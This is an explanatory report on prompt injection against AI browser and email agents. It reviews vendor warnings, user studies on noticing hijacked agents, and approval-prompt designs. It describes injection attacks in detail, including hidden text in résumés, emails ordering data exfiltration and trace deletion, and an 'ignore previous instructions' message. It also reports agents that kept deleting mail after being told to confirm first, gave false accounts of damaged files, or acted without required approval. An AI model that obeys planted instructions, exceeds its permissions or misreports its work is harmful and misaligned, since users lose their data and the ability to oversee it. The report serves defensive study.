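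ChatGPT's new built-in browser keeps its cookies separate from Chrome's, so a user starts signed out and adds accounts one at a time. The Chrome extension uses whatever accounts are open in Chrome. OpenAI suggests the built-in browser for public pages and the extension for work that needs an existing login. For many users, the old choice between two modes is now a choice between two products, and the built-in browser's help page presents it mainly as a matter of convenience.

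Microsoft warns that Copilot is automatically signed in to any site it can access where the user is signed in, and suggests deleting cookies first or starting with a new browser profile. Anthropic recommends a separate profile without banking, health or government accounts. This takes some effort, and people who have never made a browser profile may not bother. Brave spares users this step by always running its agent in an isolated profile with its own cookies and logins, according to Thurrott's *Brave Makes New AI Browsing Mode Available for Early Testing*.

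The same reasoning applies to connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as a mailbox or a file store. For *Enterprise pros examine how ChatGPT's agent mode prompts can go awry* (2025), IT Brew asked OpenAI how companies could prevent agents from exposing data. OpenAI declined an interview and referred the reporter to its help page, where the tips included disabling any connector that a task does not need.

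#### Give narrow instructions

OpenAI's example of a bad instruction is "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". That instruction lets the agent act on what it finds in the emails, so a request planted in one of them looks like part of the task. If the user instead asks the agent to list the senders of unread messages, it has no obvious reason to obey an email that tells it to forward a bank statement.

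A precise instruction probably also helps the vendor's software catch actions the user didn't ask for, because a vague request gives it less to compare each action with. Claude in Chrome has a second system that compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a comparable check in Google's agent, which uses a separate model that receives the proposed action but not the web page.

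OpenAI says narrow instructions make attacks harder but don't rule them out. In its demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, which is about as specific as most people's requests get.

#### Check confirmation requests

Agents usually ask before they send a message or complete a purchase. OpenAI tells users to check that the action is right and that the information is suitable for the person or site receiving it. The request is often the last chance to stop a hijack before it does harm, and it may be the first visible sign of one. This check works only if the agent asks and the user reads the request, and neither is certain.

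Anthropic now relies less on users to review Claude's actions. The side panel that most Claude in Chrome users see defaults to "Automatically approve", a setting in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something seems to need the user's approval. Anthropic tells people to switch to manual approval if they want to review every action. Its help article also recommends reviewing proposed actions before approving them, but users have fewer to review under the default setting.

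#### Watch the agent

Google tells users that monitoring is "the most important way to protect against risk" with auto browse. Anthropic lists warning signs, such as Claude changing the subject, opening unexpected sites or asking for sensitive information, and tells users to stop the task at once if they see any. Monitoring can help because users can often see the actions a planted instruction causes, even if the instruction itself is invisible.

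OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares watching an agent on a banking site to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. It also describes Watch Mode, which pauses the ChatGPT agent on sensitive sites if the user leaves the tab. Watching works badly for the tasks that save people the most time. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can watch Cowork's scheduled tasks, which run while the user is away, and advises against letting them send messages or handle sensitive files.

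#### Keep to trusted sites

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all recommend using agents on trusted sites. This advice has some value, but users can't tell from the word "trusted" that strangers can post on reputable sites. Anthropic does better by also warning against sites with user-generated content from unknown sources. Taken literally, that warning would rule out most shops with customer reviews and every email inbox.

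Microsoft's settings also treat well-known sites as safer. At the recommended level, "Balanced", Copilot works on popular, commonly trusted sites without asking first. Yet Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) explains that the company checks the data from every site the agent can use and marks all of it as untrusted. The software thus follows a stricter rule than the one users hear about. The stricter rule would be good for users to learn because it is also simpler: no page's content is trusted, since anyone might have written it.

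### What a reader would learn about their own email

To explain what might happen to their email account, a user who knows about prompt injection only from one of these warnings would need to understand that an incoming message can carry an instruction to the agent. They would also need some idea of what the agent could then do with their mail.

Google's help page succeeds on both points. It lists emails among the places where malicious instructions can hide, adds that the instructions may be visible to the agent but not to the user, and gives the example of an agent sending the user's Gmail messages to an outside service without the user knowing. The explanation is a few short sentences long, and its only technical term is "prompt injection".

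Anthropic's clearest example is in the post announcing the general release of Claude in Chrome. A user asks Claude to draft replies, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other emails to the attacker. The help article's less direct example is a to-do list or email with an invisible request for bank statements, from which readers could infer that their mail is at risk. The Cowork article describes a planted email containing a request to transfer $1,000. This shows readers that a message can give the agent commands, but they might conclude that only their money is in danger.

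Unlike most of the others, the Cowork article gives readers a rule they can apply to new cases. Anthropic explains that an attack is possible only when Claude both reads outside content and can take actions that could harm the user. A reader who remembers this could work out that answering email meets both conditions, as does managing a shared calendar.

OpenAI's longer posts would also pass. In one example, a user asks an agent to answer the overnight email and ends up sharing bank statements with an attacker. In another, a user asks for a summary of unread messages and the agent forwards tax documents to a stranger. But people who read only the help page for the built-in browser would learn nothing about the risk to their email, and the Elevated Risk label alone would not help them either.

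Microsoft's recipe example is narrower. It begins "Malicious sites may try to trick Copilot", so a reader could reasonably conclude that avoiding bad websites is enough. The Windows dialog gives no useful information about email, and the Windows support page mentions only documents and parts of the screen. Brave's warning that an agent might expose personal data or take unintended actions applies to email too, but readers would have to work that out themselves.

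Even the better examples in vendors' warnings are nearly all about theft. They prepare readers less well for an agent that writes to other people in the user's name, even though OpenAI chose that case for its public demonstration. They also don't explain that someone with access to a user's email can get into the user's other accounts, because many services send password resets and login codes by email, such as the one-time password in Brave's attack on Comet.

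A good example might also become outdated quickly, or its details might mislead users. The message in Anthropic's Cowork article begins by telling Claude to ignore its previous instructions, which any user would find suspicious. Users who expect attacks to look like that may skim their inbox, find nothing odd, and feel safe. A sentence about invisible text, like the one on Google's page, guards against this.

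### Candid security posts and confident launches

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in a post about security improvements to Atlas that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The statement drew attention well beyond security circles. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported it for Fortune along with outside experts' view that such risks are "a feature not a bug". In its post, OpenAI also set itself the goal that people could trust its agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". The two statements are compatible, since competent colleagues also sometimes fall for scams, but a reader who remembers only the comparison to a colleague would think the product is much safer than OpenAI's warning suggests.

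Other vendors have been about as open. Parker, of Google's Chrome security team, calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to browser agents and describes the model that plans the agent's actions as "inherently vulnerable" to it. Anthropic calls the problem an active area of research. Opera published a security post within weeks of releasing its Neon browser (Opera, 2025). In another post, it described prompt injection as one of the most common threats to such browsers and discussed a vulnerability that Brave had found in Neon. Brave says in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that it delayed publication at Opera's request so that Opera could fix the flaw first.

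Vendors have tended to say less about the risk when they launch a product. Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI's announcement of its Atlas browser mostly left prompt injection to the system card of an earlier product. The day after the launch, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, explained the risk more fully on Twitter. His post would have reached people who follow security researchers, but probably not most people who had just installed the browser.

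Perplexity knew about the problem before it launched Comet, because it had hired the security firm Trail of Bits, which showed four ways to extract a user's private information from Gmail through the browser's assistant. Trail of Bits published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026, the year after the launch, and pointed readers to Perplexity's own post on how it had addressed the findings. Commissioning such an audit and allowing its publication are good practice, but early users had to choose what to connect to Comet without seeing the findings. The Decoder reported that by December 2025 Perplexity was itself describing agents in signed-in email and banking sessions as an "unexplored attack surface".

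Marketing can also contradict the safety advice. Anthropic promotes Claude in Chrome for use on internal dashboards and vendor portals through the customer's existing logins. Its help article strongly advises against using Claude in work accounts that hold sensitive company data, or on sites containing other people's personal information. It is hard to think of an internal dashboard that clearly contains neither. Opera has advertised Neon for placing orders and replying to emails, according to the AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon*.

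Anthropic has test results to support its confidence. In its current test, which uses attacks collected by professional testers, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without extra safeguards. With all the safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, in scenarios that Anthropic rated low in severity. These strong results make it sensible to interrupt users less often. They don't show whether a customer should connect a particular account, because even a very rare hijack can be costly if the account is a company's payroll system. Anthropic seems to agree, since it still gives the strict advice in its help article and says there that the risk "is not zero".

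Brave was the exception among the launches, calling all AI browsing "inherently dangerous" in its announcement and telling testers that its safeguards would not eliminate prompt injection. Bluntness is less risky for Brave because the feature is in early testing and the company has built a reputation by exposing flaws in rival browsers. Its warning is still easier to understand than most, but it gives people little idea of what the danger is.

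Vendors also use these pages to tell users who is responsible for an agent's actions. Anthropic tells customers that they remain responsible for every message, purchase and change that Claude makes on their behalf, and Google tells users the same about Gemini's actions, including its mistakes. Neither company makes an exception for actions that a hijacker caused. Each puts this information on the same optional page that explains prompt injection, so a user who never opens it may learn of both the risk and the responsibility only after something has gone wrong.

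## Whether users notice a hijack, and which warnings help

The most direct evidence on whether warnings help people notice a hijacked agent comes from *Are You Sure?*, an experiment in which 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. People reported something odd in 8.6% of tasks when they saw only a static notice at the start, and in 25% when an alert interrupted their work. No one appears to have repeated the experiment, and contradictions in its published figures change what some of them mean. A few other studies address parts of the question, including how often people refuse an agent's request when nothing is wrong.

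### The experiment

The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). Participants received a role and a goal, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, and worked with an agent in a chat window. The materials were realistic and included PDF résumés, a working webmail program and a full code repository.

There were nine scenarios, and something went wrong in all of them. The researchers classify five as indirect prompt injections:

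- White text in a job advertisement told the agent writing a cover letter to spell "University" as "Universität".
- An invisible layer in one candidate's résumé told the hiring agent to overstate that candidate's qualifications.
- Hidden text in a patient's depression questionnaire made a medical agent report a dangerously high score.
- A comment in a job applicant's code misled the agent that was assessing it.
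- A web page at the top of the search results told a research agent to turn off its own search tool and invent citations.

In a sixth scenario, an email told the agent to collect personal details from other messages, send them to the attacker, and then delete both the email and the reply. The researchers class this as an attack on the agent's memory, but it is also a prompt injection. It is the closest of the nine scenarios to OpenAI's resignation letter.

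In one of the remaining scenarios, a planted coding guide recommended a malicious software package. In another, a travel tool's description told the agent to add $10 to a rival's price. In the last, which had no attacker, a secretarial agent failed to keep two tasks apart and copied a note about heart surgery into a flight booking.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, partly because the attacks almost always worked on it (98.9% of trial runs). Current models resist such attacks much better. The experiment is therefore evidence of what people notice once a hijack has succeeded, but not of how often hijacks succeed.

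Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Half used language models every day, 89% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 39% worked in IT or another technical job, so they probably knew more about AI than the general public. Each person did three tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. An opening tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on finishing the tasks, so that they wouldn't become suspicious.

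Each participant saw one of three warnings. The static notice appeared once, at the start. The persistent reminder was a small icon and message beside each of the agent's responses. The interruptive alert was a dialog box that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

The researchers then asked whether the participant had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the output. The perception rate is the share of "yes" and "unsure" answers. Anyone who gave either answer also had to describe what seemed wrong, and the identification rate is the share of correct descriptions.

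### What participants noticed

The researchers published percentages and group sizes, and the task counts in this table follow from them.

| Warning | People | Tasks | Perception rate | Identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 183 | 549 | 8.6% (47 tasks) | 2.7% (15 tasks) |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 180 | 20.0% (36 tasks) | Between the other two |
| Interruptive alert | 60 | 180 | 25.0% (45 tasks) | 17.2% (31 tasks) |

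The 8.6% must be a share of tasks, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of participants. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 out of 549 tasks does. The paper's overall rate of 14.1% also fits a count of tasks, since it equals 128 out of 909.

The result is less bleak when counted by person. Across the three warnings, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once. If everyone who saw a given warning had been equally likely to notice each attack, about 107 would have done so. The shortfall suggests that some people noticed repeatedly while most noticed nothing.

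The paper also labels the identification rates inconsistently. The introduction uses 2.7% for correct identification, but a different passage calls 2.7% and 17.2% "perception" rates. A reader who compared the 2.7% in that passage with the alert's 25% would think the alert had worked about three times as well as it did.

A more serious problem is that the group sizes in the methods section don't match those in the results tables. The methods section says random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people. The results tables give 183, 60 and 60, and only those numbers fit the percentages. The researchers don't explain the difference. An equal random split would practically never produce groups that uneven, so the assignment may not have been random. The researchers may, for instance, have tested the static notice first and recruited people for the other warnings later. In that case,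 the groups could differ in ways unrelated to the warnings.

If the groups were otherwise comparable, the alert clearly worked better than the static notice. The gap is too large to be chance, even if we count each person's three answers as one. The reminder probably worked better than the static notice too. But the reminder and the alert differed by only nine tasks out of 180, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore supports warning people while they work, but it is much weaker evidence that the warning has to stop their work.

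The study also can't show whether a static notice helps, because every participant got some kind of warning. Only about 24% of the static group noticed theirs. The rest effectively worked without a warning, so the perception rate with no notice would probably have been close to the static group's 8.6%. This is discouraging for products such as Microsoft's, whose first-use dialogs are also static notices.

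### What the figures leave out

Since something was wrong in every scenario, the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have had a perfect perception rate. The stronger warnings may therefore have made some people more likely to say that something was odd without making them better at telling a hijacked agent from one that was working normally.

This objection applies less to the identification rate, because participants had to describe the problem. That rate was about six times as high with the alert as with the static notice. Participants who reported something odd described it correctly about a third of the time with the static notice and about two thirds of the time with the alert.

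Even so, the alert had an advantage it would lack in a real product, because the researchers had planted the attacks and knew where they were. A vendor's software has to detect a hijack first, and when the detection is certain, it can block the action without relying on the user's judgement. An alert is most useful in uncertain cases, where false alarms are also most likely, and HAT-Lab didn't test any such cases.

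The questionnaires may also have pushed the rates up. An example questionnaire in the appendix first asks whether anything in the cover letters seemed unusual. Two questions later, it tells participants that hidden text had manipulated one of the letters and asks how severe that is. If the other questionnaires followed the same pattern, participants knew about hidden manipulation by the time they answered questions about their second task. Unsuspecting users would then notice hijacks even less often than the published rates suggest.

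Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, did measure both kinds of error. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent, six of which were malicious. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A planted note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which the agent then asks to send. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

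People who saw a conventional request, which only briefly described the next action, approved 55% of the malicious requests and 92% of the legitimate ones. Other volunteers saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and what the action would do given that history. They approved 24% of the malicious requests and 86% of the legitimate ones. Out of 120 requests of each kind, that is 37 fewer harmful approvals and seven more mistaken refusals. The extra information evidently improved people's judgement, since general suspicion would have reduced both kinds of approval more evenly.

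The study is small, with 20 people for each interface, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. The 45% of malicious requests that people refused is also not comparable with HAT-Lab's 8.6%, because the volunteers knew their job was to judge requests and saw a malicious one half the time. Somebody using an agent to clear their inbox has other things to do and will rarely, if ever, meet a hijack.

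### Why some hijacks are easier to spot

The alert helped much more in some HAT-Lab scenarios than in others. The researchers reported these perception rates:

| Scenario | Static notice | Interruptive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

If the 60 people who saw the alert were spread evenly over the scenarios, 20 did each one. Ten of the 20 would have noticed the web search attack, and three of the 20 would have noticed the email attack. The gains for web search and cover letters are too big to be due to chance, but the gains for travel and email could be.

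The researchers attribute the pattern to how hard the output is to check. An invented citation leads nowhere when the user clicks it, and anyone who reads the letter can see "Universität". A traveller would have to look up the rival company's price elsewhere to discover the extra $10. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that an alert should both tell people to check and make checking easier.

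In the email attack, the agent deleted the attacker's message and its own reply. A user who checked the mailbox afterwards would find little or nothing wrong, so even an attentive user could miss the attack. When a hijack removes its traces like this, the software has to either warn the user before the agent acts or keep a record that the agent can't delete.

Visible evidence doesn't help much either if it is buried in text that nobody reads. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, gave 39 people web tasks such as booking a flight. In one version of each task, a pop-up privacy policy contained malicious commands and false reasons for collecting sensitive data. All but one person accepted it, and 35 then entered personal information the task didn't require. They were doing the tasks themselves rather than supervising an agent, and the personal details were fictional,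 which may have made participants less careful. Still, the result suggests that a vendor wouldn't achieve much by showing users the full text of every page their agent has read.

### Stopping a hijack without recognising it

HAT-Lab measured what people reported afterwards. Those reports don't show whether people would have stopped the agent, since people can sometimes prevent harm without understanding what caused it.

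*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers some evidence of this. It tested how people respond to dark patterns, which are page designs that manipulate visitors, such as a box already ticked to share their data. In the study, 22 people did some web tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing others. They avoided pre-set choices like the ticked box in 80% of cases when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. Across all 16 patterns, they did better when supervising on ten, equally well on four and worse on two.

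Yet participants reported noticing slightly less manipulation when supervising the agent. They said they had seen none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone, though this is a small difference for 22 people. Several admitted that they had looked only at what the agent selected. Participants often protected themselves by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Operator also helped by avoiding many of the manipulative designs and asking for confirmation at sensitive steps.

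A user might stop a hijack in the same way, by pressing stop when an agent that should be setting up an out-of-office reply opens a stranger's email. But in several HAT-Lab scenarios, the agent took no strange step that a user could spot. It did the expected task and only the content was wrong, as when a hiring agent recommends the wrong candidate.

### Why people missed the attacks

The researchers identified six patterns of thinking in participants' comments. The most basic is that the task takes up people's attention. One IT professional recalled seeing no risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". HAT-Lab may exaggerate this effect because the tutorial asked people to concentrate on the tasks, though most people who use an agent at work are also trying to finish something.

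Other users check only part of the agent's work. One student said, "I only checked the first few things", and trusted the agent with the rest once those matched. This is a reasonable way to catch an agent that makes mistakes throughout, but an attacker needs to change only one result, so a few correct answers are poor evidence that the others are safe.

Some people also read the warnings as a sign of a good product. One said that an alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". This makes some sense, since a company that warns its users has presumably thought about the risk. But feeling reassured gives people less reason to check the output, which is what the warning was meant to make them do.

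The other three patterns are accepting the risk because the agent is useful, assuming that an agent that performs well must also be safe, and growing careless after repeated success. The researchers think these habits build on each other until people stop using their own judgement. This sequence is a hypothesis, because they pieced it together from remarks that different people made after 40-minute sessions and did not observe anyone going through it. They also don't say how common each pattern was.

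*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about partial checking and growing carelessness. The researchers gave 36 programmers six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent produced correct code, in two it produced an obvious failure, and in two it produced a hidden fault that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. There was no attacker, so the study concerns faulty work in general.

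Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks and 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, but people who caught the fault also spent a smaller share of their time typing, which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

An obvious failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. This is only suggestive, because those 11 tasks involved just six people, and over the whole study the catch rate was about the same before an obvious failure as after one. If the pattern holds up, an alert about one suspicious page may do little to help users notice a hijack two tasks later.

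### Confidence is a poor guide

Before starting, three quarters of the HAT-Lab participants felt sure they could spot problems in an AI system's output. The more confident participants noticed something in 8.0% of tasks and the less confident in 8.9%, a difference well within chance. How often people said they double-checked AI output made no difference in that analysis either.

The programmers were no better at judging themselves. When they missed a hidden fault and rated their confidence, they were confident or very confident in their finished work 79% of the time. After the first three tasks they saw how their solutions had done, but their average confidence barely changed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they caught the fault and 3.5 when they missed it. Vendors and employers may therefore learn more by asking people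 what they checked than by asking whether they are sure.

Tools that make checking easier may also make users overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how people find errors in records of an agent's work. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, one display helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

The HAT-Lab researchers think that a "security mindset", a habit of healthy scepticism, protects people better than confidence, but the evidence is mixed. People who noticed at least one attack had slightly less trust in AI at the start (3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.0). However, the paper's text and table give different levels of statistical significance for this difference, and a separate analysis found almost no link between initial trust and noticing. Previous trouble with AI may have helped a little. People who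 had run into problems before, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for the others.

Trust during the task was much more strongly linked to noticing. People who placed little trust in the agent's output noticed something 23% of the time, compared with 7% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about this trust after the task. Anyone who had spotted "Universität" in a cover letter would naturally say they trusted the letter less, so noticing may have caused the low trust. The finding that people who relied on their own judgement noticed more comes from the same questionnaire, so it has the same problem.

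The researchers also report that people recognised which tasks were dangerous but didn't act more safely. Participants rated the medical scenario as the most severe, at 4.3 out of 5, yet noticed something wrong in only 7.3% of cases. In the example questionnaire, the severity question comes after a description of the attack. If the medical questionnaire did the same, the ratings measure how dangerous participants thought the attack was after reading about it, not whether they realised the danger while working.

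### Whether experts do worse

One of the paper's most striking claims is that technical experts were more vulnerable than other people. The IT and technical professionals did have lower perception rates under every warning:

| Warning | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interruptive alert | 22.2% | 26.5% |

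The paper gives no significance test for these differences, and they don't appear reliable. The largest comparison, under the static notice, is 14 of 207 tasks against 33 of 342. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, even if every task were independent. Combining the three warnings doesn't make the difference significant.

The researchers put most weight on two programming scenarios. In one, none of the professionals noticed anything, while the others noticed something 8.1% of the time. In the other, the rates were 9.1% for professionals and 13.5% for the others. Judging by the percentages, the groups seem so small that each gap would have closed if one or two more professionals had noticed something. According to the appendix, the researchers gave the block containing these scenarios to people with relevant backgrounds, so participants were not randomly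 assigned to tasks.

A result on education supports the claim better. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education (p = 0.003). The p-value somewhat overstates the certainty, because the test treats each person's three tasks as independent and the researchers examined ten factors. A higher degree is also a rough measure of expertise, since it could be in any subject.

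The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues showed the opposite pattern. Beginners in Python, the language used in the tasks, fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the overall trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. Skill in Python helps people find mistakes in Python code, but it may not help them much in realizing that a planted document led the agent to recommend a particular package. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that expertise in a subject helps people catch faulty work in that subject, but nobody has shown that it makes them better or worse at noticing hijacks.

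### Trust and caution afterwards

Many of the people who missed every attack in HAT-Lab said at the end that their trust in AI had increased. This was more common with the reminder and the alert than with the static notice, and it fits the comments from people who took warnings as a sign of safety. The warnings that helped the most people notice an attack may also have falsely reassured those who still missed it.

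Ratings of how pleasant the experience was support the same conclusion. Among people shown the alert, those who missed the attacks gave an average of 4.59 out of 5, the highest of any group, while those who noticed one gave 3.96. The highest ratings thus came from people for whom the alert had failed, though the researchers take the high ratings as a sign that users value being interrupted. People who noticed an attack gave about the same rating whichever warning they saw. A company that chose its warnings by customer satisfaction might therefore choose one that mainly reassures people.

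Participants said they wanted stronger protection. When given a list of possible measures, 61% chose real-time warnings about risky output and 56% chose periodic reminders to review it. Just over half wanted the agent to ask before taking sensitive actions.

Under the reminder and the alert, more than 90% of the people who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious with agents in future. The paper's introduction attributes this figure to "deceived users", but it covers only the minority who noticed an attack, and they were perhaps the people who least needed to become more cautious. They also answered straight after an experiment about manipulated agents, when "yes" was the obvious reply, and the researchers did not check what anyone did later.

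## Approval prompts and watching the agent work

An approval prompt lets the user refuse a particular action before the agent takes it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this safeguard in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined. In principle, it can stop a hijack even if the user missed every earlier sign of one. Someone who had asked for an out-of-office reply would surely refuse a request to send the chief executive a resignation letter. But many prompts are much harder to judge than that one, and some users see so many that they approve nearly all of them.

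### From proposed action to decision

When an agent proposes an action, such as sending an email, the product may hold it for the user's approval. Some products use a fixed rule to decide which actions need approval, while others use a model. Users who don't know which actions trigger a prompt can easily take the absence of one as a sign that nothing risky has happened. Telling the agent to ask first is not a reliable substitute for these prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

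The product then describes the action, and the user has to understand what the action would do. This is easy for an email if the prompt includes the recipient and the full text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for the result. The only lasting effect was the changed word, but a person who can't read such code could not have known that.

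Next, the user compares the action with the original request. They need to remember what they asked for and have some idea of the steps it involves. Sometimes the comparison also depends on knowledge that only the user has. In an example from *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), somebody emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the agent has to decide whether to forward them. The user probably knows at once whether the sender is a relative, but a language model can only guess.

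Finally, the user allows or refuses the action, and has to know how far that decision extends. The Codex prompt included an option to approve the edit and not be asked again about the same editing command. Refusing stops one action but leaves the planted text in the agent's input, so a user who suspects a hijack should end the task instead of letting the agent try something else.

### Why the prompt usually leaves out the planted text

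When a hijacked agent asks for approval, the user normally sees the action but not the text that caused it. The software stores the action as specific fields, such as a recipient and a message. It has no similar record of what prompted the action, because the model reads the user's request and everything else as one stream of text.

The product could ask the model for its reasons, but a hijacked model's explanation is unreliable. Even without an attacker, agents often fail to report their own actions accurately. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of damaged files. Among those where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. The privacy-policy study by Chen and colleagues suggests that showing users everything the agent had read would hardly help either.

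Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer for the company's coding agent. The reviewer is a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the files and web pages the agent has read. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's secret keys to a web address for "validation". The reviewer doesn't receive the file, so that excuse can't mislead it, and it can still block the action because the user never asked the agent to send keys anywhere.

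Someone who has never heard of prompt injection could apply the same test, by checking only whether the action fits the request. This is probably why extra context helped the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study, who didn't need to recognise an attack. But a user who doesn't know why the agent proposed something odd may assume it was a mistake, refuse that one step and let the task continue.

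### What five commercial agents let users control

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. They used new accounts, connected the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the test, and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They then requested tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under each available setting. They also withdrew permission to check whether the agent lost access.

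| Agent | What the user could set | Who approved actions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | The user, and sometimes an automatic reviewer | The reviewer could act without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork | Access to files in a folder | The user | Old sessions kept their access, and the app offered no way to withdraw it |
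| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Permissions for connected services | The user, every time | No way to approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for the remote browser | No approval that the user could set | The agent freely opened Gmail, which needed permission in ordinary chat |
| Codex | Automatic review, off by default | The user, or the automatic reviewer | The setting applied to every tool in the session |

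Michael and Roesner conclude that users mostly had to choose between frequent interruptions and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot is the clearest example of the second problem. With the setting at "Needs approval", it created an email draft that the researchers had requested, but it did not ask them first. The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the user's instructions. Someone who chooses "Needs approval" reasonably expects to see every action of that kind and will take silence to mean that Claude has done nothing, even if many people would be glad to skip the prompt for a harmless draft they had requested.

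ChatGPT's agent mode used a remote browser for which users could not set any permissions. OpenAI and its model determined when approval prompts appeared, and a cautious user could not make the rule stricter.

Hidden checks could also make an agent more cautious than its user wanted. ChatGPT's ordinary chat refused to send a test email that the researchers had worded like a common injection, citing OpenAI's safety checks.

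All five products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could observe only their behaviour, some of which has since changed. They reproduced the Claude result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. In August Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A hidden exception to "Needs approval" has thus nearly become the advertised norm. OpenAI has since moved much of its browsing to newer products, so the result for agent mode no longer applies to all of its browsing tools.

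The problems extend beyond two companies. Michael and Roesner summarise a survey of 18 web agents that Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang presented at the CHI conference in April 2026. Zhang and Wang found permissions that were too coarse, and missing or deceptive options for withdrawing them. They also found that the permission that took effect could be broader than the one a user had selected for a single interaction. Even a careful user may therefore read a prompt correctly, make a sensible choice and still grant more than they meant to.

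Browser agents also give users limited opportunity to intervene during a task, according to the AI Agent Index (2025), which put them at its two highest levels of autonomy.

### Rules set in advance

People who dislike constant prompts could instead set rules once. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action individually, another had a model review the actions, and the third set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

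People who set rules did worse, blocking 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points fewer than the automatic reviewer. The main reason is that they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when asked.

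We can also use those figures to work out how well individual approval worked. At four rules per person, the 140 rules came from 35 people. Together they faced 245 unrequested actions and blocked 97, or about 40%. The people who decided on each action individually must then have blocked roughly 60%. They let about four in ten unrequested actions through, even though they knew what the user in the simulation had asked for and the day was short.

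The agent in Yan's experiment exceeded its instructions without any planted text. Whether or not an agent has been hijacked, the user has to notice that an action doesn't belong to the task. A hijack could be easier to catch if the action is as strange as a resignation letter, or harder if it looks routine.

Fewer prompts evidently didn't make people more careful in Yan's experiment, which complicates the usual advice to ask less often. People who had set rules saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who had to approve every action, yet they approved more of the unrequested actions. Perhaps having rules made them feel protected already, but the experiment can't test this because the designs differed in several ways.

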